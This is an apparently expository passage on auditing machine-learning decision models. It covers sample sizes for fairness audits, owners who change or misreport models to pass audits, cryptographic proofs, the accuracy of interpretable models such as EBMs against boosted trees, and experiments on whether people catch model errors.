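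The gap is the difference between two shares, so her estimate is within 5 percentage points of the truth if each share is within 2.5 points. To have 95% confidence in the gap, she can accept a 2.5% chance of error for each share. Setting $2e^{-2n(0.025)^2}$ equal to 0.025 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 80}{2 \times 0.025^2} \approx 3{,}506$$

About 3,500 women and 3,500 men are therefore enough. The formula has no term for the model's inputs, parameters or interactions, because each answer is either yes or no.

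The figure is also conservative, since applying the inequality directly to the difference between the shares reduces it to 1,476 per group. Halving the margin of error quadruples the required sample. For a margin of one point, the first formula requires about 88,000 people per group. An auditor can reduce the number of queries by making them one at a time and stopping once the evidence is clear, but *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) found that results remain ambiguous when the true gap is close to the regulator's limit.

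### A model that can change after the audit

A good audit result means little if the organisation can replace the model the next day. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced a way to analyse this risk. The auditor knows what type of model the organisation uses, such as decision trees up to a certain depth, but not which one. After the audit, the organisation may switch to any other model of that type, provided the new model gives the same answers to the questions the auditor has already asked, since the auditor could detect a change by asking them again.

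Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all models of the declared type, $h$ the audited model and $S$ the cases the auditor asked about. The organisation can then choose from the models that are consistent with the audit:

$$\mathcal{H}(h,S) = \{h' \in \mathcal{H} : h'(x) = h(x) \text{ for every } x \in S\}$$

Each of these models has its own parity gap. The difference between the highest and lowest gaps in the set measures how uncertain the parity gap remains after the audit. A gap can lie between −1 and 1, so this difference can be as large as 2. If the difference is close to zero, the audit result will remain accurate whichever model in the set the organisation uses next.

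Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, calculated the range for a type of model with unlimited capacity, meaning that it can produce any pattern of decisions at all. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\text{range} = 2 - (s_1 + s_0)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has checked. If she checks 10% of each group, the range is 1.8.

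Suppose an auditor checks a model's decisions on 100 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men, and finds that it flags six of the women and four of the men. The gap, the women's rate minus the men's, is two percentage points in this sample. One model consistent with these results flags all 900 remaining women and no more men. It flags 90.6% of women and 0.4% of men, a gap of 90.2 points. Another consistent model flags all the remaining men and no more women, a gap of −89.8 points. The two models' gaps differ by 180 points, or 1.8 as a proportion.

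This result is much harsher than Hoeffding's. In a population of a million women and a million men, a sample of 3,500 from each group is enough to measure the present model's gap to within 5 points. But that sample covers only 0.35% of each group, so the range for future models is 1.993.

When a type of model can produce every possible pattern of decisions, the answer for one claimant carries no information about any other, so only the number of people checked in each group matters, not how the auditor chooses them. Choosing carefully does help when capacity is low. If the auditor knows that the model flags everyone above a single income cut-off, she can sort 1,000 claimants by income, ask about the middle one, discard the half that the answer settles, and repeat, finding the cut-off in ten questions. Yan and Zhang's framework allows for such strategies, but they proved that finding the best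 one is computationally intractable in general. An auditor who does not know the type of model is in the same position as one who faces unlimited capacity.

Godinot and colleagues studied the cases in between using a toy model that stores a list of up to $m$ people to flag and clears everyone else. Suppose there are 500 women and 500 men, the list has room for 50 names, and an audit of 50 women and 50 men finds five people on it. The other 45 places could all go to women or all to men, which would move the gap between the two groups' flagging rates by 9 percentage points in either direction. This 18-point range is a tenth of what it would be if the list had no size limit.

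They also extended the theorem to types of model that can fit any limited set of answers and still predict well elsewhere, as many modern models can. But in the most natural case, where the auditor checks the same share of both groups, their lower bound on the range is zero or negative, so it rules nothing out. Their experiments are better evidence about such models.

### Capacity in practice

Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network), decision trees and boosted trees, with about 500 settings in all, such as different limits on tree depth. The models predicted whether 395 pupils would pass an exam, whether 6,172 American defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend, and whether 22,268 people in the AdultIncome dataset earned more than $50,000. Each audit covered a random 10% of the people in a dataset. To measure capacity, the researchers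 replaced the real outcomes with coin flips and checked how well each type of model could fit them.

The range rose with capacity on all three datasets. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons had a very small range at every setting, so a random audit was nearly as informative about a future model as about the present one. On AdultIncome and the pupils' data, tree-based models could reach the maximum capacity, and the range was then close to its upper limit. With only 395 pupils to fit, some simpler models also became hard to audit. The effect was weak on COMPAS, where no type of model had a capacity above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

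For each type of model, the researchers also identified the setting that predicted best on new data. On COMPAS and AdultIncome, these settings had low capacity and were easy to audit, even for boosted trees. An organisation that only wants accurate predictions will therefore often end up with an auditable model. If it wanted to escape scrutiny, it could instead choose the setting that is hardest to audit, and in most cases it would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

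Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access. Their results also suggest that regulators could limit model capacity, for example by setting a maximum depth for the trees, instead of banning complex models. An honest organisation would have lost little under such a limit on the two larger datasets. But the experiments covered only three datasets, and the largest model type was far smaller than a modern language model.

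Some changes to a model are legitimate, for instance when the economy shifts and old predictions stop working. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, let the owner announce what type of model it will adopt next. The auditor then looks for models of that type that have the same parity gap as the current one. If the owner offers a finite list of candidates, a sample of roughly

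$$\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

cases is enough, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidates, $\epsilon$ the margin of error and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. With a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 86,000 cases for a thousand candidates and 136,000 for a million. A thousand times as many models requires only 58% more cases.

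For infinite families of models, the number of cases an audit needs grows in proportion to a measure of capacity that counts only patterns relevant to comparing the two groups. This measure is never larger than the standard measure of how hard the models are to learn, so checking a gap should take no more data than reconstructing the model. If the capacity is unlimited, no sample is large enough. Ajarra and Basu tested the method by replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases from COMPAS, their estimate of the gap was off by about 2.3 points. The test used a limited selection of candidate models, and the method depends on model owners being truthful about their plans.

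### Untruthful answers

An organisation might also give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. In 2025 Reuters reported an example outside predictive scoring, in which Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements and repeatedly removed the advertisements those searches would turn up.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, asked whether an auditor can detect false answers by comparing them with her own records of correct ones. They proved that this fails if the audited organisation knows which records she will use, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. An auditor should therefore not rely on a public dataset.

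Private records help, but not always enough. The researchers simulated audits of 100 to 5,000 cases, using models that predicted employment from census data for Minnesota or recognised features in photographs of celebrities. When the task was to tell whether someone was smiling, a large enough audit made it impossible to hide unfairness. In the other tests, some unfairness could be hidden even in the largest audits. This was true of logistic regression as well as boosted trees, so using a simple model did not solve the problem. The results depended on how predictable the outcome was. Unmanipulated models make few mistakes about smiles, so false answers stand out. False answers are harder to spot among the many mistakes such models make about employment, and would probably also make about benefit overpayments.

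False answers are also hard to catch because an organisation may need only a few to hide a disparity. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that in a balanced audit of 400 people, two false answers are enough to hide one percentage point of disparity. By their formula, an auditor who already knows the true answers for 20 of those people would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the deception. They propose requiring the organisation to label a much larger set of cases and using a cryptographic method to hide which ones the auditor reads. The organisation would then have to falsify many more answers to be sure of passing, which would make it easier to catch. The method works for any type of model and requires no changes to it.

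### Exact questions about one decision

Even an auditor who has the entire model can struggle to answer some questions about it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how long a computer takes to answer questions about a single decision. "Fast" in the table means the time grows manageably (as a polynomial) with the size of the model. "Hard" means no known method is fast for every model of that type, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

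| Question about one person's decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| In exactly how many combinations of the other facts would it be the same? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

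Neural networks do worst on this test, which supports the view that complexity obstructs oversight. Of the two simpler types, linear models are better for finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision, while trees are better for exact counts.

The comparison did not include boosted trees, but a short argument shows that they can be hard to audit too. A tree three questions deep can check a condition such as "has moved house, or has no children, or is over sixty" and output 1 if it holds. If a model adds up 400 such trees and flags scores of 400, it flags only people who meet all 400 conditions. Finding out whether any combination of facts would meet them all is the satisfiability problem, the textbook example of a hard problem.

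Hardness in this sense concerns the worst models of a given type as they grow larger, so the model the contractor delivered may be much easier to audit. If a question leaves only twenty yes/no facts open, a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations. It cannot try every combination of 290 open facts, so the auditor then depends on the model having a structure that specialised software can exploit.

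An auditor can also estimate how often the decision stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing 738 random combinations of the open facts is enough to get within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, for any model. But sampling can't establish that a decision always stays the same. If one combination in a million is an exception, 738 samples will almost certainly miss it. A rule that a complex model may do something only rarely is therefore much easier to enforce than a rule that it must never do it.

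### Many subgroups at once

A model can treat women and men equally overall and still treat older foreign women badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied audits that look for badly treated subgroups like this one. The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. An auditor can define a subgroup by requiring, excluding or ignoring each characteristic, so twenty yes/no characteristics give $3^{20}$ subgroups, or about 3.5 billion.

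Estimating the share of people flagged in one subgroup to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 cases. Being 95% confident about all 3.5 billion estimates at once takes about 5,100 cases in each subgroup, roughly seven times as many, so the amount of data is not the main difficulty. One case can count towards many subgroups, although small subgroups may not contain enough people.

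The harder part is finding the worst-treated subgroup without checking billions of them one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is computationally equivalent to a learning problem that is hard in the worst case, even when simple rules define the subgroups. The difficulty comes largely from the number of subgroups, so replacing the agency's boosted trees with a readable model would not remove the need to search. Kearns and colleagues still built a practical search from ordinary machine-learning tools and tried it on data about crime in American communities. Such a search can find a badly treated subgroup, but if it finds nothing, one may still exist.

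*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies fairness audits of several groups in which the auditor chooses her questions. It proves a lower bound on the number of questions she needs, and this bound rises with measures of how varied the possible models are.

### Proofs about a secret model

The trouble with changing models disappears if the organisation can't change its model unnoticed. Where auditors have a legal right to the file, they can compare its digital fingerprint with that of the model in use. Where the owner keeps the file secret, cryptography offers a substitute:

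1. The agency publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model and a random number. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the agency can't later produce a different model that matches it.
2. The agency produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model has a certain property, such as a parity gap below two points on an agreed set of records. The auditor's computer can check the proof, but learns nothing else about the model's parameters.
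3. With each decision, the agency supplies a further proof that the committed model produced it.

If the agency does all three, the set of models consistent with the audit shrinks to one, and capacity no longer matters.

The proofs turn a calculation into equations and test them at random points, where a false claim would almost certainly fail. With one common technique, an auditor can check a sum of about a million terms in twenty short rounds of questions, without adding up the terms herself.

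Producing a proof takes far longer than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times in published systems for large models. The table below gives times for models of different sizes. These are only roughly comparable because the machines range from a laptop for the first four rows to a data-centre processor for the last. The figures come from *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

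| Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 38 inputs | Upper limit on the parity gap | 0.003 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
| Logistic regression, 38 inputs | Predictions for a dataset of 45,222 people | 5.4 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
| Three-layer neural network, 38 inputs | Predictions for the same dataset | 40 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
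| Neural network, 47 million parameters | Upper limit on the parity gap | 343 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters | One text of 16 tokens (word fragments) | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large | One text of 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Language model, 13 billion parameters | One text of 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |

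The fast proofs of an upper limit give no useful guarantee about the actual parity gap. The gap can't exceed 1, but every limit that Zhang and colleagues proved was above 1. For one logistic regression, the real gap was 0.192 and the proved limit was 10.32. For one neural network, the real gap was 0.087 and the limit was over 2,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose, and suggest using them as scores to compare models with the same structure.

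Proving each prediction on an agreed dataset establishes the gap on that dataset. This takes less than a minute for models of the size that many agencies and lenders use, but longer for large models. A 7,000-case audit of the 13-billion-parameter model, with 2,048 tokens per case, would need about 65 days on one processor to generate the proofs. Proving times are falling quickly, though. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token, which would cut the 65 days to between one and two. Part of the gain comes from a faster processor, and the system does not yet keep the model secret.

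*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) lets the owner of a boosted-tree model prove that it was fitted to a committed dataset by the standard procedure. The proof runs every training case through the finished trees, then checks that each split was the best available. It can handle the trees in parallel, but the work still grows with their number. The method needs slightly modified training software, whose accuracy was within 1% of the original's on the datasets tested. Melissaris and colleagues also found security flaws in earlier proof systems, some of which would have let a cheating owner pass.

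*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that claims proved in this way are relative to the dataset the owner has committed to, and it does not address owners who forge or hand-pick that dataset. A lender could therefore prove a small gap on records that look nothing like its applicants, unless someone else chooses the records. A proof about the model also does not cover what caseworkers do with its scores. If a claimant asks why the agency flagged her, a proof can confirm that the committed model did so, but it cannot explain why.

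## How much accuracy simple models give up

Researchers have tested on hundreds of datasets whether complex models predict better. When the data are tables of facts about people, the most accurate model is usually complex, but its lead is often small, and the size of the lead depends on how simple the alternative has to be.

### How the comparisons work

To compare two models, researchers fit both to the same past cases and test them on cases they held back. If they tested on the cases used for fitting, a flexible model could score well merely by memorising them.

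For yes/no outcomes, a common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose an agency tests a score on five claimants. The two it overpaid score 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each overpaid claimant with each of the others gives six pairs. The overpaid claimant scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guesses give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

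AUC measures accuracy across the whole ranking, but an agency with enough staff to investigate only 2% of claims mainly needs accuracy at the top. Two models with the same AUC can differ a lot there. They can also differ in how well they rank a small group, such as self-employed claimants over sixty, because so few people barely affect the overall AUC.

Researchers also skew a comparison when they tune one model's settings, such as the number of trees, more carefully than its rival's. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tried about 200 combinations of settings for most of their models and found that even then the winner depended on how they used the tuned versions. CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first when each model used its single best combination, but three other models, two of them neural networks, overtook it when the researchers combined several tuned versions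 of each model.

The data may also be unrepresentative. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons and kept only 51. The rest included duplicates, tiny or flawed datasets, and some without a real prediction task. Careful researchers also often clean the data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for example, deleted every row with a missing value, but a benefits agency has to score claimants whose files are incomplete.

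### Models made of curves

Early comparisons often set a complex model against a linear one or a short decision tree. Generalized additive models, which date from the 1980s, lie in between. They give each input its own curve, read a number off each curve and add the numbers up. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), the type Amsterdam chose for a welfare score, also includes a few tables for pairs of inputs:

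$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, each $f_j$ is a curve for one input and each $f_{jk}$ is a table for one pair of inputs. The software builds the curves from small decision trees, as boosted-tree software does, but each tree may use only one input, so all the trees for that input add up to a single curve. The software then looks for the pairs that would improve the predictions most.

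With invented numbers, the benefits agency's score for one claimant might look like this:

| Term | The claimant's facts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −3.0 |
| Earlier overpayments | One | +1.1 |
| Monthly swing in income | 30% | +0.7 |
| Months since last move | 4 | +0.4 |
| Age | 34 | −0.1 |
| Recent move and children | Moved, has two children | +0.3 |
| Total | | −0.6 |

A total of −0.6 gives a predicted chance of $1/(1+e^{0.6})$, or 35%. An auditor can see exactly how much each fact contributed. If the curve gives −0.1 to people who have not moved for years, and the pair table gives them 0, the claimant's total without the move would have been −1.4, a chance of 20%. The auditor can also check the whole age curve to see whether the score climbs after sixty, and she could do neither by reading 500 boosted trees.

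An EBM gets harder to read as the number of inputs grows. With the contractor's 300 inputs, it would have 300 curves and might keep thirty of the 44,850 possible pairs of inputs. Each curve would be easy to understand, but few auditors could keep all of them in mind.

Overlapping inputs cause a subtler problem, because the software may split one effect between two curves so that each looks harmless. If the agency records both "months since last move" and "months at present address", an auditor who wants the effect of moving house may have to find both curves and add them. Pair tables make the curves ambiguous even without overlap. If the agency adds 0.2 to the curve for everyone who has recently moved and subtracts 0.2 for the same people in the pair table, every prediction stays the same but the curve looks steeper. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency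 in Car Insurance* (2025) calls this a known weakness of additive models with interactions and points to a method for separating the effects in a standard way. It also matters how much the curves change when someone refits the model. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) notes that nobody had formally measured this before.

### The case against black boxes

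In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She argued that post-hoc explanations mislead because they do not faithfully reproduce the model's calculation, and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her co-authors added that most methods reach similar accuracy on tabular data.

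Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. Both were right about two times in three. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, but its vendor replied that the score uses only six inputs, so COMPAS may not be a complex model. In a more direct test of complexity, Dressel and Farid fitted a flexible model to seven inputs, and it did no better than the linear one.

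In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for about 4,000 American families, such as a teenager's school grades or an eviction. They could use nearly 13,000 variables. The best predictions were poor and only slightly better than those of a regression with four variables. The data may have contained few patterns for complex models to detect, either because the outcomes depended largely on chance or because the survey left out important factors.

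These results concern a few outcomes that nobody could predict well. Later researchers have compared complicated models with EBMs and similar simple models on many more datasets.

### Predicting long-term unemployment in Switzerland

Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, ran one of the most realistic tests, using records from Swiss unemployment offices. Several countries use statistical scores to identify jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment, although Switzerland currently does not. The data covered about a million cases from 2014 to 2019, with 57 facts about each, such as age, previous income, language skills and the type of job sought. Räz counted people as long-term unemployed if they drew benefits in each of their first twelve months without work, and about one in five did.

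He trained five types of model on one year's jobseekers and used them to predict the next year's outcomes, as an employment office would have to. He did not use the 2019 cases until he had finished all his other experiments. The table gives the AUC for each year. XGBoost is a widely used boosted-tree program.

| Year predicted | Logistic regression | EBM | Random forest | Standard boosted trees | XGBoost |
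|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.7523 | 0.7681 | 0.7565 | 0.7684 | 0.7750 |
| 2016 | 0.7496 | 0.7674 | 0.7560 | 0.7721 | 0.7739 |
| 2017 | 0.7482 | 0.7630 | 0.7518 | 0.7686 | 0.7706 |
| 2018 | 0.7443 | 0.7607 | 0.7490 | 0.7670 | 0.7697 |
| 2019 (final test) | 0.7589 | 0.7593 | 0.7435 | 0.7504 | 0.7619 |

XGBoost performed best every year. From 2015 to 2018 it was 0.007 to 0.009 ahead of the EBM and 0.022 to 0.025 ahead of logistic regression, so the EBM closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. In the final test, XGBoost's lead over these two interpretable models shrank to 0.003 or less, and they both beat the other two complex models. Räz suspects that the standard boosted trees had fitted quirks of the earlier years, but he can't explain why logistic regression improved.

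Räz concludes that Rudin's claim is not entirely correct, because there is a small gap in accuracy. His choices affected the size of the gap. He allowed the EBM only thirty pair tables to keep it readable, although more tables would have made it more accurate. He also kept XGBoost's original settings after a search found others that would have raised its average AUC by about 0.002. He warns that some records may contain information entered after the outcome was known, which would make all five models look better than they are.

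Räz then simplified the EBM by removing the least important inputs five at a time and refitting the model after each cut. Dropping up to a third of the 57 inputs reduced accuracy only slightly. A model with only five inputs still had an AUC of just under 0.74, about 0.035 below XGBoost's for the same year. With fifteen inputs, the EBM still outperformed logistic regression from 2015 to 2018.

Some of the curves were jagged. The one for previous income had sharp drops and spikes that a domain expert judged to be artefacts, and an official would struggle to justify giving someone a higher score because their income fell on a spike. Räz replaced five such curves with smooth ones. The smoothed income curve had a pattern that people could discuss, in which risk rose with income up to about 4,000 francs, fell until 6,000 and rose again after that. Smoothing reduced the AUC modestly, and more in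 one year than in the others.

Most employment services that use a complex model for this purpose use a random forest, which was less accurate than the EBM in all five years. If the Swiss results apply elsewhere, those services could switch to a model that is more readable and more accurate.

### What a gap in AUC means for people

Differences in the third decimal place are easier to judge as numbers of people. In Räz's analysis, a 30-input EBM flagged about 49% of all jobseekers when the cut-off was low enough to catch 80% of those heading for long-term unemployment. If 20,000 out of 100,000 jobseekers were heading for long-term unemployment, the model would correctly flag 16,000 of them and wrongly flag about 33,000 other people.

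To estimate how these numbers change with the model, suppose the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. The share of the other 80,000 jobseekers that a model wrongly flags is then

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.8) - \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The AUCs for 2015 give the following estimates.

| Model | AUC | People wrongly flagged per 100,000 |
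|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.7750 | 32,800 |
| EBM | 0.7681 | 33,800 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7523 | 36,100 |

Using the EBM instead of XGBoost would lead to about 1,000 more wrong flags, and using logistic regression would lead to about 3,300 more. With the AUCs from the 2019 test, either interpretable model would lead to only about 400 more.

The cut-off matters more than the choice between these models. If the employment service using the EBM settled for catching 75% of the people at risk, it would wrongly flag about 5,100 fewer jobseekers and miss another 1,000 who needed help. How serious 1,000 extra errors are also depends on what happens to the people concerned, since an unnecessary fraud investigation can do much more harm than an unnecessary offer of training.

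### Results across many datasets

The small gap in Switzerland is typical of EBMs on tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets. They tuned both groups extensively over 68,500 runs and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

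*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports similar figures. On 24 real datasets, the average AUC was 0.9094 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, and 0.9080 for the EBM, which nearly matched XGBoost. The study also proposed two more compact models, which trailed these three by 0.006 to 0.014 on average across all its datasets. Shortening the model therefore reduced accuracy more than limiting interactions, which had almost no effect. Similarly, in the credit-file test, most of the five-variable regression's loss of accuracy came from discarding inputs.

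One study compared complex models with simple models limited to about seven elements. The best complex model beat the best simple one on 69% of the 90 datasets, usually by a little and in a few cases by a lot. The simple models did at least as well on the remaining 31%. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by some of the same researchers, says that a more explainable model could be used without sacrificing accuracy for almost 70% of their datasets. That figure fits the study's results only if small losses in accuracy are ignored.

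That comparison left out EBMs, which would probably have narrowed the gap. It also picked the best model on each side by its score on the test cases. The complex side had up to six types of model and the simple side had three, so the complex side had more chances of a high score by luck. One practical finding was that a small model trained to copy a complex model's predictions was slightly more accurate, on average, than one trained on the original outcomes, possibly because the complex model filters out some of the noise.

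Agencies can't always tell in advance which simple model will work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. For yes/no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best on it. An agency that tries only one simple model and finds it inaccurate has therefore not shown that it needs a complex one.

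### If many models fit equally well

Rudin and others have a more general reason to expect simple models to do well. Real data are noisy and limited, so many different models can fit them almost equally well. If $L(h)$ is the error of a model $h$ and $h^*$ is the most accurate model available, the set of good models is

$$\mathcal{H}_A = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \epsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ contains all the models under consideration and $\epsilon$ is the extra error that someone is prepared to accept. If the set is large and varied, the argument goes, it probably includes an interpretable model.

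*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) concludes more cautiously that a trade-off arises only when the set contains no interpretable model. It would therefore be a mistake to assume beforehand either that interpretability reduces accuracy or that it never does. Even an enormous set may contain no simple model, for example if it consists of a million slightly different random forests.

In the Swiss results, which models belong to the set depends heavily on $\epsilon$. If an employment service accepts an AUC up to 0.01 below the best, the full EBM belongs in all five years and logistic regression only in 2019. If it accepts a loss of only 0.005, neither belongs before 2019. The five-input EBM does not belong at either threshold. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for models with dozens of curves, but much less convincing for very small models.

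Some kinds of simple model cannot capture certain patterns at all. Suppose three unrelated facts are each true of half of all claimants, and overpayments occur exactly when an odd number of the three apply. No single fact or pair of facts helps predict an overpayment, so an EBM could only guess. A decision tree three questions deep would get every case right, and anyone could read it. If the same rule covered twenty facts, the tree would need about a million leaves. Real data are rarely this extreme, but in the comparison behind the INSEAD article, complex models tended to have a larger advantage when no weighted sum of the inputs could separate the two outcomes.

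When many models are equally accurate, an agency's choice between them can decide who gets investigated, because two models that are each wrong about 10% of people may disagree about as many as 20%. Using the most accurate model is therefore a weak defence of any one decision, and a regulator can reasonably ask whether the agency looked for an equally accurate model that was simpler or fairer.

### Where complexity pays

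Complex models have the clearest advantage when individual inputs mean little by themselves. The brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about an X-ray, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. INSEAD Knowledge lists medical images, face detection and generative AI among the uses for which a black box may be the only feasible option. *Interpretable Machine Learning* disputes this for computer vision and cites neural networks that remain accurate while making part of their reasoning visible. But nobody could read the whole calculation of these networks.

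Text is similar, and it matters to lenders and agencies whose files contain letters or caseworkers' notes. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks have been most useful in credit scoring for data such as text and networks of borrowers, while boosted trees have remained the standard for ordinary tables.

A model with thousands of inputs is hard to make both accurate and readable. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) tested additive models on one dataset with 4,296 inputs and another with 5,000. Among models with one curve per input, versions limited to 500 inputs were the most accurate, and versions limited to 50 were less accurate than competing models. An auditor could review 50 curves in a day, but probably not 500.

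Larger samples can also favour complexity, because more data make it easier to tell real interactions from noise. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found neither type of model consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases or more inputs, but this advantage shrank over the years. The review has limited relevance to big agencies, since the median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven inputs and most of the networks were small. A large sample also does not guarantee that a complex model will do much better. Räz had more than 160,000 cases a year, and his EBM was within 0.01 of XGBoost.

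Simple models used to be competitive on small samples, but a new kind of complex model has changed that. Developers train a large neural network in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A lender then gives the network past loans and their outcomes along with a new application, and it returns a prediction without further fitting. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one such network, these models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods of predicting default on 14 datasets and found that the newest pretrained networks were the most accurate on average, with the largest gains where data were scarce or defaults rare.

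Comparisons of EBMs with boosted trees alone may therefore understate how much accuracy simple models now give up. Pretrained networks are also harder to interpret than boosted trees, because each prediction depends on both the network and the table of past cases that the lender supplies. But Baesens and colleagues suggest that if many banks used the same method, supervisors might need less effort to review each bank's models.

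## Experiments on whether people can inspect models and explanations

A readable model may be nearly as accurate as a complex one, but it helps oversight only if the people who read it notice its flaws. Researchers have tested this by showing people different models and recording how well they predict each model's outputs and correct its mistakes. They have also tested post-hoc explanations, which are meant to give people a similar understanding of complex models.

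### Correcting a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a model to help them. One version of the model used two inputs and gave a price in dollars:

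$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

Another version kept these weights and added six more inputs, such as the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Combining the two versions with the two presentations made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

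The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who practised on ten apartments before seeing twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were included to test whether participants would notice a bad prediction. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Its price under the formula is $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the two extra bathrooms.

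People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, while those who saw the eight-input formula did worse than even those who saw no formula. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its formula hidden. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model's predictions.

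Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment. They stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The two groups did not differ significantly on the two-bathroom apartment. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, produced much the same results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from unusual details of the apartments, and two further experiments support this. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before learning there would be a model. Seeing the formula then no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning in red that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse when there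 was no warning. Estimates improved with the warning, and there was no significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who did not.

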